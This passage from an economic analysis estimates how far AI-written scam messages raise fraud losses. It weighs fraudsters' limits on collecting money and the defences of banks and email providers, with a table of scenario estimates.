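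If banks use AI to stop a tenth of the transfers that would otherwise have succeeded, losses from the affected crimes rise by only 3.5%, since 1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035. Total losses rise by 1.4%, or $7 billion. If the same tools also prevent a tenth of the other 60% of losses, AI reduces total losses by 4.6%.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Change in total | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
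|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up message-writing | +14.8% | +$15 billion | +$74 billion | +$148 billion |
| Fraudsters can collect only 15% more money | +6% | +$6 billion | +$30 billion | +$60 billion |
| Banks stop a tenth of the affected transfers | +1.4% | +$1.4 billion | +$7 billion | +$14 billion |
| AI also prevents a tenth of other losses | −4.6% | −$4.6 billion | −$23 billion | −$46 billion |

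This calculation should include only the improvements in defence that AI causes. If banks would have stopped the same transfers with ordinary software, those savings would also occur without AI and so would not reduce AI's uplift.

Where defenders intervene also matters. If email companies instead block a tenth of the scams, fraudsters' potential takings are still 23% higher than before (1.37 × 0.9 ≈ 1.23). Their network can handle only a 15% increase, so losses still rise by 15% and the uplift remains $30 billion.

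The estimate could be higher if easier work attracts new fraudsters, because the 37% limit applies only to existing ones. If the number of fraudsters grew by 20%, output could rise by 64%, and the first estimate would increase from $74 billion to $129 billion. The estimate that includes the limit on collecting money would still be $30 billion unless the newcomers brought their own bank accounts and helpers.
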